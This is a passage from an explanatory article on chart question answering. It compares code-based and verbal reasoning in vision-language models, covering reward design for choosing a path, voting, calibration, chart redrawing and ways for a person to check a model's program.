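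The training method partly caused the fall to 18.4%. The untrained model scored 29.8% on CharXiv with code, so imitating solutions for tidy ChartX charts made it worse. Reinforcement learning on the same charts raised the score to 37.0%. Tang and colleagues still call that result critically low, though chain of thought scored only 2.4 points higher. The gap on ChartX was also small, with the code specialist answering nine more questions out of 500 correctly than the specialist that reasoned in words.

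Extra training on code didn't help. Another copy of the model was trained first on a large collection of charts paired with plotting code, and then with reinforcement learning. It scored 69.2% on ChartX but only 32.0% on CharXiv.

### Teaching a model to choose

Their next model chooses between code and direct reading for each question. It begins its answer with a marker for one of the two paths. On the code path it writes the chart's data as a data frame and calculates from it, and on the direct path it reasons in words. With $c$ for the chart, $q$ for the question, $s$ for the choice of path and $y$ for the full response, the probability of a response is

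$$P(y \mid c, q) = P(s \mid c, q)\;P(y \mid c, q, s).$$

For training, the researchers took 4,800 charts from the ChartMimic collection and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the questions. Reinforcement learning then favoured answers that earned more than the average of several attempts at the same question. The reward is the weighted sum introduced earlier, here with the weights they chose:

$$R = 0.8\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{dec}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{data}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{form}}.$$

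The reward for the choice, $r_{\text{dec}}$, depends on the annotators' label. The model gets full marks for a correct answer on the labelled path, partial marks for a wrong answer on that path, and nothing if it takes the other path. Only answers on the code path can earn $r_{\text{data}}$, the reward for an accurate table. A correct answer in the right format, with a perfect table if there is one, therefore earns these totals:

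| Path the model takes | Chart labelled for code | Chart labelled for direct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Direct | 0.85 | 1.15 |

Without $r_{\text{dec}}$, the totals for both kinds of chart would be 1.00 for code and 0.85 for direct reading, so the model would have an incentive to write code every time. Tang and colleagues saw this behavior when they trained versions with parts of the reward removed. The accuracy and code-use figures are percentages.

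| Parts of the reward | Average accuracy | CharXiv accuracy | Code use on ChartX | Code use on CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 61.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer, format and table | 60.9 | 39.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Answer, format and choice | 61.4 | 43.3 | 50.4 | 0.7 |
| All four | 62.8 | 44.3 | 76.0 | 10.1 |

Both versions without $r_{\text{dec}}$ settled on a single path for all four benchmarks. With $r_{\text{dec}}$ but no reward for the table, the model varied its choice but used code on only 11.0% of ChartBench questions, compared with 66.6% for the full version.

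### How much choosing helped

The researchers compared the adaptive model with two others that they also trained by reinforcement learning, one that always wrote code and one that never did. These are the scores in per cent on the full test sets:

| Model | ChartX | ChartBench | ChartQA | CharXiv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never code | 61.5 | 52.8 | 86.6 | 43.8 | 61.2 |
| Always code | 64.0 | 54.0 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 61.7 |
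| Adaptive | 65.6 | 54.8 | 86.4 | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Adaptive model's use of code | 76.0 | 66.6 | 98.3 | 10.1 | – |

The adaptive model has the highest average, but it leads the model that always writes code by only 1.1 points and the one that never does by 1.6. On CharXiv, it beat the model that never writes code by half a point, or about seven questions out of 1,323. Its largest lead over the better of the other two models is 1.6 points, on ChartX, where a score of 65.6% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way from sampling alone. All three models answered the same questions, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than you would expect from that margin. On ChartQA, the three scores are within 0.3 points of each other, so whether the model wrote code hardly mattered.

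Training the model helped more than letting it choose between code and chain of thought. Before training, code scored 9.6 points below chain of thought on CharXiv, and after training the gap was 1.9 points. The adaptive prompt alone did not help. It recommends code as the first choice, and the untrained model used code on 92.9% of CharXiv questions and scored 22.8%, compared with 38.4% using chain of thought.

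The study's stronger result is that the model learned to write code for most ChartX questions but few CharXiv questions, even though its training charts came from neither benchmark.

### Accurate tables and right answers

The reward for the table has three parts:

$$r_{\text{data}} = 0.2\,r_{\text{col}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{row}} + 0.7\,r_{\text{values}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{col}}$ is the share of the true columns that the model's table includes, $r_{\text{row}}$ is 1 if the number of rows is right and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{values}}$ is the average share of correct entries per column. A number has to be within 1% of the true value to count as correct.

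If the model misreads the wind chart's 2023 bar as 46 and gets everything else right, the Year column is entirely correct and the Output column is three-quarters correct. $r_{\text{values}}$ is then 0.875, and $r_{\text{data}}$ is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6125, or about 0.91. If all four output values are wrong, $r_{\text{values}}$ is still 0.5 because the year labels are correct, and $r_{\text{data}}$ is 0.65.

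On ChartX, these scores were closely related to whether the model's final answer was right:

| Table score $r_{\text{data}}$ | Answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 48.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60.5% |
| Above 0.8 | 85.6% |

Nearly half the answers were right even when the extracted table was poor, so Tang and colleagues' conclusion that accurate extraction is a prerequisite for a right answer is too strong. A question may need only one or two of the values in a table, and those may be correct. A mostly accurate table can also lead to a wrong answer. The wind table with the misread 2023 bar belongs in the top group, but it gives the wrong growth from 2023 to 2024.

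The charts themselves may also explain part of the relationship. A tidy chart with printed values makes the table easier to extract and the question easier to answer by any method. Giving the same model the true table for each chart, as FUGU did with coordinates, would separate the two effects.

During training, accuracy rose on questions where the table scored above 0.6 and fell on the others. Tang and colleagues think this shows the model was learning not to guess. Alternatively, the easier charts may have moved into the higher-scoring group as extraction improved, leaving the harder ones in the lower group.

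### Code that nobody runs

The paper describes the code path as performing computations, but the model itself appears to do them. The code model is prompted to write Python that redraws the chart, then describe its reasoning step by step and give the answer. No step returns an interpreter's output to the model. Software reads the data frame during training, but only to score it.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how much sea freight grew from January to December on a stacked area chart. The adaptive model wrote a table of 48 values and a line of code for the subtraction, then worked out the correct answer in text, 370,000 − 150,000 = 220,000. The chain-of-thought model read the two values as about 100,000 and 250,000 and answered 150,000.

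In another example, a scientific figure has four panels, each for a different value of a parameter called alpha. The question is in which panel two strategies for controlling an infection differ most at time 15, and the correct answer is 0.8. The model that always writes code answered 1.2, while the adaptive model read the panels directly and got it right. Tang and colleagues blame the code model's invented table. But a program that used its numbers would have given the correct answer:

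```python
alpha = [0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2]
optimal = [0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.45]
game = [0.7, 0.65, 0.55, 0.4]
gaps = [o - g for o, g in zip(optimal, game)]
print(alpha[gaps.index(max(gaps))])  # 0.8
```

The model had typed these values into its data frame but judged the gaps "from the plots" instead of using them. The plotting code in its answer also refers to a column named `t` that the data frame doesn't contain, so Python would have stopped with an error. The model answered anyway because nothing ran the code.

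The study therefore compares two ways of writing down reasoning, and neither uses an interpreter to compute the answer. Codex lost most of the benefit of programs when it had to work out their results itself. The loss is probably smaller in this study, because the model can write its intermediate results in words and most chart questions need little arithmetic. But the scores for code could be higher with an interpreter.

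CharTool trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to use an interpreter and a cropping tool. It gained 8.0%, presumably in percentage points, on CharXiv's reasoning questions, according to Wizwand, a site that summarises research papers. The adaptive model gained 5.9 points on CharXiv over the untrained model's chain of thought.

### The boundary moves with the model

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller and a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows accuracy in per cent after reinforcement learning.

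| Model size | Style | CharXiv | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Never code | 21.3 | 20.4 |
| | Always code | 36.7 | 56.5 |
| | Adaptive | 33.6 | 51.6 |
| 32 billion | Never code | 35.9 | 55.8 |
| | Always code | 44.5 | 60.4 |
| | Adaptive | 47.5 | 61.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter model clearly did best when it always wrote code. Tang and colleagues suspect that the long adaptive prompt, which asks the model to choose a path and then follow it, was too much for a small model. With that prompt, the model averaged 3.2% accuracy before training. Oddly, its chain-of-thought scores fell with training, from 31.9% to 20.4%. On ChartQA, it scored only 41.8% with a chain of thought, compared with 82.3% with code. The gap is so large that it probably reflects answers in an unusable form more than misread charts.

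With the 32-billion-parameter model, code beat chain of thought on CharXiv by 3.6 points before training and 8.6 points after, even though CharXiv's charts were expected to suit code least. The adaptive model scored highest on CharXiv at this size, which suggests that some questions still suited direct reading. However, the larger model's average was below the 7-billion-parameter model's 62.8%, so something in the set-up may have held it back.

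These results are a problem for fixed labels. The annotators judged whether code could represent a chart, without considering which model would write it, but the same CharXiv questions favoured words at 7 billion parameters and code at 32 billion. For a given model $m$, the useful test is whether

$$P(\text{right} \mid c, q, m, \text{code}) > P(\text{right} \mid c, q, m, \text{direct}).$$

Tang and colleagues suggest that future work could have a model learn the boundary from its own successes and failures.

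### Later work on when to use tools

TinyChart chose between programs and direct answers by looking for keywords. Since late 2025, research on when to use a tool has mostly covered images in general, and the tool often enlarges part of the image. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) reports that models call tools they don't need and that this can disrupt correct reasoning. *Act Wisely* (2026) calls the habit "blind tool-use reasoning" and finds it in many open models. Some training encourages it, such as CharTool's, which gives the model a bonus for using a tool.

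The usual remedy is more reinforcement learning. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) describes a model that first decides whether a question requires zooming in. If so, it crops the relevant region and continues reasoning with the enlarged picture. Otherwise, it answers in text. This saves computation and avoids misleading crops.

*Beacon* (2026) offers a way to measure whether a model chooses well. It gives each model permission to use tools without requiring them, and separates questions that are easy without tools from those that are hard without them. With $N$ for the total number of responses,

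$$\text{Tool-Gain} = \frac{\text{hard questions answered correctly with a tool}}{N}, \qquad \text{Tool-Harm} = \frac{\text{easy questions answered wrongly with a tool}}{N}.$$

Suppose a model gives 100 responses. It uses a tool on 20 hard questions, getting 9 right, and on 40 easy questions, getting 4 wrong. Its Tool-Gain is 9% and its Tool-Harm is 4%. A model that never uses a tool scores zero on both, so *Beacon* also measures how well a model avoids tools when it doesn't need them and uses them when it does. Unlike human labels, these measures account for what each model can do without tools.

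The survey *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026) recommends programs for questions with a lot of arithmetic, once the model has located the values. That advice fits programs in which the model types the values it has read, but a program that measures the image can also help find the values.

### What tools add for current models

The charts that resist conversion into a table are now among those where tools help most. Surge AI's Chartography includes contour maps, 3D surfaces and Bode plots, which engineers use to show how a system responds to different frequencies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives scores on its 100 tasks with and without tools. The tools were a cropping function and a computing environment that held the image and standard software libraries. These are averages over five runs, in per cent:

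| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 |

Tools at least doubled every score. With them, Opus 5 went from 13 points behind Fable 5.1 to about 3. Much of the difference between the models therefore came from reading charts by eye. Anthropic says that letting models analyse and crop images with code can be much more cost-effective than having them think for longer. This fits Surge AI's finding that models that reasoned for longer often kept a misreading instead of correcting it.

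The scores don't show how much of the gain came from code and how much from cropping, or which chart types gained most. Because the models could decide when to use the tools, the results don't support writing a program for every question.

The gains from tools are smaller on CharXiv's reasoning questions. jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.5% without tools and 89.9% with them, and Fable 5 at 88.9% and 93.5%. On another Surge AI benchmark, which asks professional questions about long PDF documents, tools left Fable 5.1's score almost unchanged, at 85.1% compared with 85.4%.

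Precise measurement isn't enough when the answer depends on a rule the chart doesn't state. One Chartography task asks for the size of a riprap apron, a bed of stones that protects the ground where water leaves a pipe. The flow in the question is below the range plotted for that size of pipe, and engineers use the lowest plotted value on the curve in such cases. When Surge AI tested models without tools, every model missed this rule, and most extended the curve beyond its end. A program that extended the curve more precisely would still give the wrong answer.

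## Checking a program's answer

Suppose a program returns 6 TWh for the growth of wind output from 2023 to 2024, when the right answer is 4. The output doesn't reveal the error, but the program contains the values and formula that produced it, and it gives the same result every time it runs. A chain of thought also contains values and steps, but a checker has to redo its arithmetic, and the model may follow different steps on a second attempt.

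### What each check can test

Because a program runs the same way each time, a checker can change one value and see what happens to the answer:

```python
def growth(y2023, y2024):
    return y2024 - y2023

for y2023 in [47, 48, 49]:
    print(growth(y2023, 52))  # 5, then 4, then 3
```

Changing the 2023 reading by 1 TWh changes the growth by a quarter, so that reading is worth rechecking. This test doesn't require running the model again.

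The checks below each test only some of the four conditions for a right answer.

| Check | Correct reading ($R$) | Program fits the question ($Q$) | Program runs ($X$) | Expected form ($F$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the program | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Vote over several programs | If the misreadings differ | If the mistakes differ | Yes | Partly |
| Redraw the chart from the values | If the error is visible | No | No | No |
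| Compare the values with the chart | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compare the formula with the question | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A repair loop relies on the first row alone, which is why it leaves silent errors in place.

### Voting over several programs

A model that writes a program five times may make a slip in one or two of them. The system can run all five and return the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. If each program is right with chance 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

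$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.94.$$

In a 2022 result that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites, voting raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems by 17.9 points with no extra training. The independence matters, though. Here are two invented sets of five programs for the growth from 2023 to 2024:

| Program | Separate slips | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 − 48 = 4 | 52 − 46 = 6 |
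| 2 | 52 − 48 = 4 | 52 − 46 = 6 |
| 3 | 52 − 46 = 6 | 52 − 46 = 6 |
| 4 | (52 − 48) / 48 × 100 = 8.3 | (52 − 46) / 46 × 100 = 13.0 |
| 5 | 52 − 48 = 4 | 52 − 46 = 6 |
| Vote | 4 (three of five) | 6 (four of five) |

In the middle column, the vote removes one misreading and one wrong formula. In the last column, the model reads the 2023 bar as 46 every time. The vote still removes the wrong formula, but it returns 6, a wrong answer with more votes than the right answer got in the middle column.

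More programs don't help in that case. *Odds Law* (2026) contains a theorem about voters who share a cause of error. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the shared cause leaves each voter right less than half the time. If a model misreads the same bar in the same way on one chart in ten, thousands of programs will still give the wrong answer for that tenth of the charts. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters $n$ correlated ones are worth:

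$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the correlation between voters, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five programs are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more programs never raises that number above two.

Vision models do repeat the same errors across attempts. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports three runs of a Gemini model on questions about videos. A majority vote over the runs scored 77.38, lower than a single plain call (78.54), because two or more runs often contained the same misreading, such as counting one object twice across two shots. Voting can also hurt accuracy on hard text problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting over 64 answers from small models did worse than taking a single answer on most of a set of hard science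 problems. The researchers tried to use the agreement among a few answers to predict which problems would benefit from a vote, but this failed.

A vote works better when it combines methods that are likely to fail in different ways. DePlot, for example, took a combined vote over programs and chains of thought. One program could also use values the model estimated by looking at the chart, while a second measures the bars in pixels.

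Majority voting can fail on charts without printed values, because the programs' answers may all differ slightly. If five programs return 3.6, 3.9, 4.1, 4.4 and 6.0, for example, no answer has a majority. The median, 4.1, is within the 5% margin of the right answer, so it is more useful than a vote here.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

The size of the majority in a vote might indicate how far to trust the answer, even when the vote doesn't change it. In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) tested whether agreement predicts correctness better for programs than for chains of thought. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed as the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

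They measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error. It sorts the questions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model has 90% agreement on 60 questions and gets 80% of them right, and has 50% agreement on another 40 and gets 30% right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. A lower figure is better. These are some of the results:

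| Questions | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, program | LLaMA2-70B, chain of thought | LLaMA2-70B, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Counting objects | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Working out dates | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Repeating words as instructed | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Across four models and five sets of questions, programs were better calibrated in 15 of 20 comparisons, including all ten with OpenAI models but only five of the ten with Meta's LLaMA models. Programs were also usually more accurate, which could have explained their better calibration. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the calibration advantage remained for the OpenAI models but disappeared for LLaMA.

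Kabra and colleagues suggest that programs are better calibrated because they vary less. Most programs set up the values, calculate, and return the result, and only the calculation differs much between attempts. But too little variety can make programs agree even when they are wrong. When the researchers sampled from LLaMA2-70B with almost no randomness, its ten programs became nearly identical. On GSM-Hard, the calibration error then rose to 0.38, and only 46% of the answers were right.

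The calibration error also doesn't measure how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. When it wrote programs, text-davinci-003 got 98% of the object-counting questions right, and its ten answers almost always agreed. That gives a low error of 0.02 even if agreement was just as high on the 2% it got wrong.

All of these questions were in text, so the models had the correct numbers. With a chart, ten programs could agree on a wrong answer because they all use the same misread bar. Models that reason at length also seem to repeat their wrong answers more. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Weighting votes by a measure of confidence did not beat a plain majority vote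 in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark after statistical correction. Agreement among a 2026 model's programs is therefore probably weaker evidence that their answer is correct than the 2023 results suggest.

### Redrawing the chart

A program can be checked directly against the original image, the only evidence that doesn't come from the model. Derendering means recovering the data table or plotting code that could have produced a chart image. Running that code draws a new chart, and differences between the two charts point to errors in how the model read the original.

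Shen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *RECODE*, built a system around this idea with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. A text-recognition step extracts the labels and numbers in the image.
2. The model writes five programs that should each reproduce the chart. It handles one panel at a time, first the axes and labels and then the data. The prompt rules out random functions, because the model otherwise tended to draw random data with roughly the right shape.
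3. The system runs the programs, and a critic, here a simple formula, compares each new image with the original. The closest one wins.
4. The model receives the original, the winning program and its image, lists the differences and writes five revised programs. The critic picks the best again. This happens twice.
5. The model answers the question from the final program and the original image.

The critic is the mean squared error between the images. With $I_i$ for the value of pixel $i$ in the original, $\hat{I}_i$ for its value in the redrawn chart and $N$ for the number of pixels,

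$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(I_i - \hat{I}_i)^2.$$

These are the scores in per cent. Geometry3K consists of school geometry problems with diagrams.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | RECODE |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 58 | 77 |
| ChartQA | 89.4 | 93.2 |
| Geometry3K | 90.8 | 94.2 |

Most of the gain on CharXiv came before any revision. Choosing the best of five first drafts gave 73%, the first round of revision added three points, and the second added one.

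The researchers also tested each part of the method on 200 CharXiv questions. To know the true code for every chart, they had Gemini write code for each one, drew new charts from that code, and corrected the answers by hand to match. Gemini got 75% right from the image alone and 93% from the true code alone. When it had to write the code itself, a simple prompt gave 78%. Working through the chart in parts, banning random data and adding text recognition raised this to 89%, and choosing among five candidates raised it to 92%. Using Gemini as the critic worked no better than the pixel formula and cost more. These charts were easier than the originals because Gemini's own code had drawn them all.

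The comparisons leave some doubt about how much the redrawing itself contributed. RECODE needs at least 16 calls to the model per question, while the baseline uses one, and Shen and colleagues don't report what a vote over several direct answers would have scored. The ChartQA figure is also hard to interpret, because the paper lists the earlier model MatCha at 90.2%, which was its score on the machine-written questions alone. If RECODE's 93.2% is also for that half, it is weak evidence of how well RECODE handles the harder human-written questions.

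### When the redrawn chart looks right

Shen and colleagues expect that a point at 75 that the model has read as 72 will stand out in the redrawn chart. It may not stand out to the critic. Suppose the image of the wind chart is 800 pixels wide and 600 high, with bars 60 pixels wide on a white background, and each terawatt-hour is six rows tall. Two programs redraw it:

- Program A has the 2023 bar at 46 instead of 48 and everything else in the right place. The bar is 12 rows too short, so 720 pixels are white instead of blue.
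- Program B has all four values right, but its title is a few pixels too far to the left. About 4,000 pixels are black in one image and white in the other.

With pixel values from 0 to 255, the error is about 37 for Program A and about 540 for Program B. The critic would choose Program A, which gives a growth of 6 TWh. After two rounds of revision, RECODE's average error on the 200 test questions was still 1,913, about fifty times the error caused by the misread bar.

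The revision step could still correct the bar, because the model also looks for differences itself. But it has to notice a gap of 12 rows with the same visual ability it used when it misread the bar.

Sometimes even an identical picture doesn't settle the values. If an axis stops at 60 and a bar runs off the top, the bar looks the same whether its value is 61 or 90. With $\text{draw}(C)$ for the image that program $C$ produces,

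$$\text{draw}(C_1) = \text{draw}(C_2) \;\not\Rightarrow\; C_1 \text{ and } C_2 \text{ contain the same data}.$$

A worked example in *RECODE* shows how a plausible picture can contain invented data. The chart has six jagged lines over 750 days. The model estimated nine points on each line, joined them, and added a sum of sine and cosine waves to make the lines look rough. It named the right line, but its answer refers to "the exact underlying data points", though all of them are estimates.

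Redrawing also leaves the final calculation unchecked. Another example asks how many of eight panels show two statistical methods reaching a certain value halfway between two points. The model correctly answers seven, but for one method in the sixth panel, its explanation uses 0.55 and 0.75, while the printed program contains 0.45 and 0.65. The paper may have printed a different version of the program. Either way, the model averaged the numbers in prose instead of running code on the values that the redrawing had checked.

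Later work checks a chart's appearance and its data separately. *ChartNet* (2026) gives a redrawn chart one score for how similar the image is and another for whether the plotted numbers match. For *Chartographer* (2026), a benchmark built from reconstructed charts, people reviewed the reconstructions, including the values, and rejected those that had lost what the question depended on.

Redrawing works much better when the chart is stored as vector graphics, as in many PDFs, which record the coordinates of each point as numbers instead of pixels. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes software that reads these coordinates, redraws the figure with the same plotting library and compares the data-carrying parts byte by byte. An exact match is strong evidence that the data are right. Converting the PDF to another format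 first loses much of this precision, so the original document is a better starting point than a screenshot.

### Trying other digits

Writing five programs takes five times as much computation as writing one. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) produces extra candidates with almost no extra computation. When a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every alternative, and most systems discard these probabilities. The method keeps them for every digit and operator in the program and uses them to draw replacements at random. If the model wrote `52 - 46` but gave an 8 nearly the same probability as the 6, many of the variants will contain `52 - 48`. Ordinary software can generate and run the variants without calling the model again.

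The next table gives results for one program alone and for one program with five such variants. GSM8K scores are accuracy in per cent. In Plot2Code, a vision-language model writes code to reproduce a plot, and the score reflects how well the text in the reproduction matches the text in the original.

| Test | Model | One program | With five variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 72.63 | 76.19 |
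| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 82.71 | 84.76 |
| Plot2Code | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 39.44 | 41.89 |
| Plot2Code | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 36.70 | 42.48 |

Several of the plotting examples are fixes for programs that failed to run. In one, the program crashed because it gave a scatter plot 200 horizontal positions but 100 vertical ones, and a variant with equal numbers of each ran. The text score is weak evidence of whether the data were right.

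The gains also depend on having the reference answer. Garg and colleagues scored every candidate against it and kept the best, so the GSM8K figures measure how often at least one candidate was right. Adding candidates can't lower that number. Someone with a new chart has no reference answer and would need another way to choose, such as taking a vote among the candidates or redrawing the chart.

The method doesn't suit misread bars very well, because it changes one digit at a time. A model that gives 49 and 51 similar probabilities might write 49. Changing the first digit gives 59, and changing the second is as likely to give 41 as 48. Getting 51 requires changing both. Still, a checker could use the probabilities to find the digits the model was least sure of, even without new programs.

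### Searching for a program that explains an answer

POE, an earlier system introduced in *Visualization Question Answering using Introspective Program Synthesis* (Chen, Yan and Feng, 2022), checks whether a program fits the question. It gets candidate answers from TaPas, a model that answers questions about tables, and works back to programs that would produce them. The tables come from the software specification used to draw the chart, so POE doesn't have to read values from an image.

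One example is a stacked bar chart of whether people in various countries expect the economy to improve, stay the same or worsen. The question is "Which country's economy will get most worse over next 12 months?" TaPas ranks Brazil first, Japan second and Greece, the right answer, third. POE then does the following:

1. It searches for short programs that would return the candidate answers. Instead of complete programs, it looks for outlines with gaps, such as "find the country with the highest value in column ___". This outline covers Brazil, which has the highest "Improve" value, and Greece, which has the highest "Worsen" value.
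2. It fills the gaps so that the words in the question, the table and the program correspond. "Most worse" is close to "Worsen" and has nothing to do with "Improve", so the gap gets "Worsen". POE also favours outlines that resemble common code.
3. It runs the best program, which returns Greece.

POE answered 370 of 629 questions correctly (59%), compared with 274 (44%) for an earlier system called VisQA and 229 (36%) for TaPas alone. POE corrected 39% of TaPas's failures, or about 156 questions, but its net gain over TaPas was 141, so it also turned about 15 right answers into wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls these rescues and regressions and recommends counting them separately, since a net gain hides the regressions. RECODE's results don't include such a count.

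POE depended mostly on matching words. It still solved 357 questions without the outlines, but only 194 without the matching step, when most searches ran out of time. The matching had limits, because a question about "countries in Asia" needs knowledge that neither the table nor the program contains. Models in 2026 can write a suitable program directly, so few systems would need this search. But looking in the formula for a counterpart to each important word of the question is still a good way to check it, and a person can do this without software.

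### What a person can check in a minute

Suppose the question is by what percentage wind output grew from 2023 to 2024, and the model returns this program:

```python
wind_2023 = 46
wind_2024 = 52
print((wind_2024 - wind_2023) / wind_2024 * 100)  # 11.5
```

The person should check the values first. A ruler laid across the top of the 2023 bar meets the axis four-fifths of the way from 40 to 50, so the value is 48, not 46. The 52 is right. The person can also check whether the axis title includes "thousand" and whether each value belongs to the right bar, since a variable called `wind_2023` can contain the solar figure.

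The formula is also wrong. "Grew from 2023" means that the increase should be divided by the 2023 output, but the program divides it by the 2024 output. Fixing only the value gives 7.7%, fixing only the formula gives 13.0%, and fixing both gives the right answer, 8.3%.

If the program contains a finished answer, such as `answer = 11.5`, there is no formula to check, and the person has to treat it like a direct answer. If the program measures the image, the person can compare the axis labels and final reading it used with the chart. Some systems, such as ChartAgent, also produce pictures of the outlined bar for their own checks, and the person can inspect those too.

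A program with sixty values takes longer than a minute to check, but some values matter more than others. If the question asks for a maximum, the person can check the few tallest bars. If it asks how many bars are above some level, they can check the bars near that level. Comparing the number of values in the list with the number of bars catches missing and invented values. These checks are faster when the extracted values are next to the chart, and side-by-side checking is one of the design goals of *ChartRevive* (2026), a tool that turns chart images into editable charts.

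On a chart without printed values, a careful person may be unable to tell 47 from 49. Running the program with each value gives growth of 10.6% and 6.1%, and that range reflects the uncertainty in the reading better than a single answer of 8.333333333333332.
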